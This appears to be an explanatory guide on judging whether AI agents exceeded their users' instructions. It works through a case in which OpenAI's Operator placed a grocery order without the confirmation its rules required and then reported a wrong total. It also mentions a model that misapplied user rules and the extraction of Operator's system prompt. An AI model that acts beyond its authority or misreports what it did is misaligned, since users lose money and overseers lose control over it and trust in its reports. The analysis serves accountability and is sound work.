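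One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote standing rules |
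|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an action beyond the task | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which postponed the decision. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved each action remained statistically reliable. The rule writers had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions without affecting any necessary one, but only 10 of the 35 rule writers chose it.

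The people, money and messages weren't from the participants' real lives, and the four categories were broad. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave a similar result. The higher approval rate may partly reflect which actions the "ask" rules sent back to participants.

Most of these people hadn't recorded a decision in advance, which matters to an adjudicator because an "ask" rule is evidence that the agent needed permission but doesn't show what the answer would have been. Once the user has approved the lounge pass, she has authorised it, even if it wasn't part of the original task. Her approval can also conflict with what she said earlier. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule referred an unrequested action to a participant who had said before the day began that the assistant should never take it. Participants approved 24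 of these actions. Some may have changed their minds and others may have clicked without thinking, and the record of approvals doesn't distinguish the two.

A clear rule can also fail because software misapplies it. Yan built a separate system in which a model sorted an agent's tools into categories so that the user's rules could apply to them. In a simulation, a "never" rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A user whose rule fails this way has a strong claim that the agent deviated, because her limit is on record and the agent crossed it.

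### Recording what is still undecided

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a fuller record with a defined place for each part of an instruction. Their April 2026 paper divides it into four "contracts", covering what the task means, what information the agent may rely on, which methods it may use and what it has authority to do. In their example, an employee's meeting has moved and an agent has to rebook the trip:

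- **Meaning:** the traveller must arrive before the meeting starts, in the same cabin class unless someone approves a change. If the meeting time is missing, the agent has to ask.
- **Information:** the agent must use the current travel policy and flight availability less than 15 minutes old.
- **Method:** it checks the booking and the policy before searching, may hold a fare, and releases the hold if it can't get approval.
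- **Authority:** it may act alone only on domestic trips in the same cabin, when the fare rises by no more than $200.

An action falls within the agent's "delegation envelope" if it satisfies all four contracts. Since an agent often can't be certain of this, Armesto and Kolb also give a version based on probability:

P(the action satisfies all four contracts) ≥ α(R)

Here *R* is how serious the action is, and α(R) is the confidence the agent needs before acting alone. That threshold never falls as *R* rises, so an agent needs at least as much confidence to buy a ticket as to hold a fare. Satisfying the contracts one step at a time isn't always enough, because some rules apply to combinations of steps. For example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

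Armesto and Kolb's proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiment. They acknowledge that their record exposes ambiguity but doesn't remove it, though exposing it would still help with deviation claims. If the ticket buyer's record had a field for "near the stage" marked "ask if more than one area qualifies", the adjudicator would know that she hadn't chosen an area and that the agent needed to consult her. This is much better evidence of a gap in her instructions than her recollection after a bad concert. But a blank field is ambiguous unless filling it in was required, because she may have had a firm view and skipped the question. Long forms would also bring back the problem of unread terms.

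### Records that do not connect

Even accurate records may not settle a dispute if different companies hold them. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from her account, the agent's provider has her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be correct, but none links the charge to the task she gave.

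The purchase could go through because she had connected the agent to her account weeks earlier. The retailer receives a valid access token, which lets the agent use the account, but it isn't told that today's instruction was only to search. Luitel proposes that the provider keep her original words beside the limits it derived from them, so that an investigator could compare the two. Every request would include a reference number for the task, which each company would keep in its records. The retailer would check the limits before completing the order, and the user would get a receipt in plain language, even if the retailer blocked the purchase.

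AP2 already supplies part of this. A retailer that required a mandate would have refused the shirt order, because the user had never signed one. AP2's mandates and receipts also share hashes that link the order to the payment. But as Luitel points out, AP2 doesn't specify how to store or retrieve those records. Its specification says an automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate would be very useful and suggests requesting it with the payment's transaction number, but leaves the details for later.

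US law may eventually require better records. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, and it was still a bill when Luitel wrote about it on 24 August. It covers agents that a user has authorised in a documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require them to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority and for keeping records that others can audit. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. NIST's own draft paper on agent identity, from February 2026, starts with agents working inside a single organisation and leaves for later those from untrusted outside sources, which would usually include a consumer's shopping agent.

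## A disputed purchase worked through from complaint to finding

Geoffrey Fowler's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (Washington Post, 2025) describes how Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used its own web browser, bought him a dozen eggs for $31.43. OpenAI accepted that Operator had made a mistake, so the overall verdict isn't in much doubt, but some parts of the finding are harder to reach than that suggests.

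Fowler told Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase.

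The eggs cost $13.19. Operator also paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag. It never asked for permission. Afterwards it reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

### Stating the claim

Fowler makes at least three complaints: Operator bought eggs without permission, the eggs weren't cheap, and Operator reported the wrong total. An adjudicator should assess each one separately.

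Fowler had asked for the cheapest eggs he could get delivered, and Mercato wouldn't deliver a single $5.99 carton. Four cartons would have come to $23.96 before any delivery fee. This weakens his complaint that the eggs cost more than double Mercato's price. The $3 priority fee is harder to defend if slower delivery was available.

The rest of this example concerns the first complaint, that *Operator placed an order on Fowler's account when his instruction did not permit it to place any order without his approval.* This wording leaves out the price and Fowler's word "rogue". It's best to work from the agent's log, or failing that the original article, because details change in retelling. For example, Riedl and Desai give the price as "after taxes and fees", but Fowler's list contains no tax.

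### The standard and the moment

The standard is what Operator could reasonably have understood from Fowler's words and the circumstances when it clicked to place the order. Fowler's message about extra eggs therefore counts, but not his reaction to the alert or OpenAI's apology, which came later. Operator's earlier decision to move to Instacart was reasonable for an agent looking for the lowest price.

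Operator also had standing instructions from OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes a copy that Johann Rehberger obtained in January 2025. It required Operator to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, but not before adding things to a cart. The adjudicator would need to check whether this version was still in force when Operator bought the eggs. If it was, the adjudicator does not need to choose between Fowler and OpenAI as principals, since neither wanted an unconfirmed order.

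### Two versions of the file

The preparer keeps a full file and gives the adjudicator a shorter one first.

| Material | Full file | First file |
|---|---|---|
| Fowler's instruction, address and message about extra eggs | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's standing instructions and public description of Operator | Yes | Yes |
| The logins, and the fact that they gave access to saved cards | Yes | Yes |
| Pages Operator opened before checkout | Yes | Yes, without Instacart's prices |
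| The checkout screen | Yes | No |
| The order, the card alert and Operator's report of $19.68 | Yes | No |
| Fowler's article and OpenAI's reply | Yes | No |

A blinded file should normally include everything the agent had seen, and Operator had seen at least some of the price. Here the preparer leaves the price out at first, because $31 for a dozen eggs is hard to ignore and the adjudicator doesn't need it to decide the claim that Operator wasn't allowed to place *any* order. Once the adjudicator has answered that question in writing, the preparer adds the checkout screen, because the price matters to whether Operator should have asked.

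The file needs a record of the screen Operator saw, because the card statement shows fees that may not have been visible there. That record could be hard to get from anyone but the agent's developer. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) checked 330 merchants with online stores and found only 18 where an agent could work out the total price from what the merchant published.

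The adjudicator also needs a question that doesn't hint at what happened. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave fifteen people cards describing possible purchases by an agent, without indicating which details had been varied. For each card, participants chose the most the agent was allowed to do: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. The adjudicator can offer the same three choices for the eggs.

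People who follow AI news may recognise the case, and it may be in a model's training data. The preparer could change the eggs to milk and rename the shops, as long as the instruction keeps the same form.

### Three readings of "find"

Fowler's instruction has three plausible readings:

- **Find only:** Operator reports the cheapest eggs and stops.
- **Find and propose:** it may fill a cart and offer to order, but has to wait for his approval.
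- **Find and buy:** it may place the order without coming back to him.

The verb "find" favours the first reading. Fowler had recently used it in another task, when he asked Operator to go into his Comcast account and "see if you can find me a less-expensive plan". Operator reported a plan, he asked for the full price, and the deal turned out to be a bad one. In that request, "find" meant reporting an option and leaving the decision to him. Operator may not have had access to that session when it looked for eggs, so this is better evidence of how Fowler uses the word than of what Operator should have known.

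His address and logins fit all three readings, because Operator needed them to see what delivery would cost. The message about extra eggs favours "find and propose" over "find only", because someone who only wanted a price might not bother with a minimum order. But he said the extra eggs were for *checking* the final price, and there is little point in checking a price if the agent is free to pay it.

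The best evidence for "find and buy" is OpenAI's advertising. *Introducing Operator* (2025) mentions ordering groceries and suggests saving a prompt for restocking on Instacart. But it also says that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. A user who had read that could leave the room without typing "don't buy anything", so Fowler's silence about buying isn't much evidence that he permitted it. The adjudicator should ask him whether he knew about the confirmation rule before the purchase.

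Fowler wrote afterwards that he had told Operator only to find cheap eggs. That account is accurate, but it adds little to the instruction itself.

### Putting numbers on the readings

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people want an agent to buy things unsupervised. Accenture's *Consumer Pulse 2026* (2026) reports that 32% of 25,590 consumers were ready to hand over purchase decisions, but only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. Gartner (2026) found that 31% of 322 American consumers would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies, and concluded that people want to keep the final decision. Both surveys came about a year after Fowler's egg purchase. They covered the general public, whereas Operator's users paid $200 a month and were probably keener to delegate.

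Shimizu and colleagues found more willingness to allow automatic purchases. When the item suited the buyer, the price was normal and returns were possible, 26 of 63 answers (41%) allowed an automatic purchase, 33 required confirmation and four ruled out buying. The cards were about clothes, shoes and hotels, and people imagined themselves as the buyer, so these results are only a loose guide to groceries.

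The table uses a 20% prior for "find and buy", between the 9% and the 41%. All the figures are illustrative. The likelihood for each wish is a guess at how often someone who had that wish would ask an agent to "find" something without mentioning an order. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
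| Find and propose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Find and buy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

"Find only" is only slightly more probable than "find and propose", and moving four percentage points of prior from the first to the second would reverse their ranking. That doesn't affect the claim, because neither reading permits an unconfirmed order, and together they have a probability of 94%.

Only a very large change would raise "find and buy" to 50%. If the likelihoods stay the same and the other two readings stay in the same proportion to each other, its prior has to rise from 20% to about 80%. If the priors stay the same, even a likelihood of 100% would raise "find and buy" to only 38%. With the more generous prior of 41%, its likelihood would have to be about 59%. People who wanted an immediate purchase would then have to say "find", with no mention of ordering, about as often as people who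 only wanted information.

### Whether Operator should have asked

The test for asking, p × L > c, needs three figures. The chance that Fowler didn't want the order is 0.94. Operator seems to have believed that the total was $19.68. If the eggs were worth $6 to Fowler, an unwanted order at that price would cost him about $14. Suppose answering a question on his phone would cost him $1 worth of attention:

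0.94 × $14 ≈ $13, which is far more than $1

Asking was worthwhile unless the chance that he would object was below about 7%. The loss is about $25 based on the real total, but the adjudicator should use that figure only if Operator could have seen the missing fees. OpenAI's standing instruction required Operator to ask in any case.

If the agent had asked Fowler to approve an order for $19.68, his approval would not have authorised one for $31.43. If it had asked about the full amount, he might have approved it, as people in Yan's experiment often did with actions they hadn't requested, and the failure to ask wouldn't have caused his loss. His alarm at the alert suggests he would have refused, though by then the money was gone.

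### What a rerun would add

Rerunning the task could help explain why Operator didn't ask. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. That average covers many kinds of action, but if it also held for groceries, there would be about a 19% chance that 20 reruns would show no missed confirmation (0.92²⁰). An investigator would need about 36 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

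The reruns should compare Fowler's wording with "find the cheapest eggs but don't order them" and "find the cheapest eggs and order them". If Operator skips the confirmation equally often with all three, Fowler's choice of verb wasn't the problem. If it stops placing orders when told not to, it probably took "find" to include buying, although that alone wouldn't explain why it ignored the rule about confirming.

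Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, used a similar design to test their company's assistant, Fo. Some of the test requests suggest an action without authorising it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft email the user hasn't approved. Each is paired with a control in which the user does approve and the agent must send the email, so an agent can't do well just by never sending anything. Every task ran three times. Three models with only basic instructions avoided unauthorised contact in 45% to 68% of runs, and Fo did so in 93%. With its guardrails on, Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the software held them until the user replied. A similar check at Instacart's checkout could have stopped the egg order, whatever the cause.

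It may be too late to rerun Fowler's case properly. OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator that May, and the new model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the same result for the agent that succeeded Operator in July. If a current agent asked before buying eggs 36 times in a row, that would be very weak evidence about the original model.

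### The finding

The adjudicator should record the finding in four parts, so that anyone can challenge one without reopening the others.

1. **What Fowler probably intended.** He wanted to know the cheapest way to have a dozen eggs delivered, and may have wanted Operator to offer to order them. He did not intend it to order without his approval. The probability is 94% on the illustrative figures. The evidence doesn't settle whether he wanted a proposal.
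2. **Whether the agent's reading was reasonable.** A competent assistant with the same instructions would not have thought it could place the order, so Operator deviated. The record doesn't establish whether it misread "find" or failed to apply the confirmation rule.
3. **Whether it should have asked.** Yes, immediately before placing the order, and with the full price.
4. **Who bears the loss.** OpenAI should reimburse Fowler for the $31.43, less what the eggs were worth to him. At Mercato's price of $5.99, that leaves $25.44.

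The fourth part is a judgement about fairness, and a court might disagree after reading OpenAI's terms of use. Instacart received an ordinary order from Fowler's own account and delivered it. Riedl and Desai note that a card company can often reverse a payment when an agent exceeds its authority, but a reversal could leave Instacart paying for OpenAI's mistake. OpenAI had announced the confirmation step and was the only party that could make it reliable. Fowler could have watched the screen, but the confirmation step was supposed to make that unnecessary. Keeping the eggs doesn't mean he ratified the order, because he couldn't easily return them.

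OpenAI's admission belongs in this last part because it is good evidence that Operator failed to follow OpenAI's rule. But OpenAI had no special knowledge of what Fowler meant.

### The same eggs for $3

Now suppose the whole order had cost $3, including delivery, and nothing else was different. Fowler might have written a cheerful column about it.

| Part of the finding | At $31.43 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|
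| What Fowler intended | No order without his approval | The same |
| Whether the reading was reasonable | No, Operator deviated | The same |
| Whether it should have asked | Yes, clearly | Yes, but the cost test is closer |
| Who bears the loss | OpenAI, for $25.44 | Probably no loss to allocate |

The first two parts stay the same because Fowler typed his instruction before he knew what the eggs would cost. He may have meant "buy them if they're a bargain", a fourth reading that would permit the $3 order. But nothing he wrote supports it, and an adjudicator who thinks of it only after seeing the low price should be suspicious of it.

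The third part can change, because the price was on the screen before Operator acted. The most Fowler could lose is now $3, so the expected loss is 0.94 × $3 = $2.82. That still exceeds the $1 cost of asking, but it wouldn't if the question interrupted something important. OpenAI's rule would require Operator to ask in either case.

Fowler would lose nothing, since the eggs would be worth more than he paid, and he might happily approve the purchase afterward. Engineers should still count it as a deviation, because an agent that buys without asking at $3 may also do so at $31.

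A company can check its adjudicators by giving half of them the $31.43 version of a case like this and the other half the $3 version. If the two groups disagree about what the user intended, the price has influenced their answers, and they should decide intent without seeing the price.
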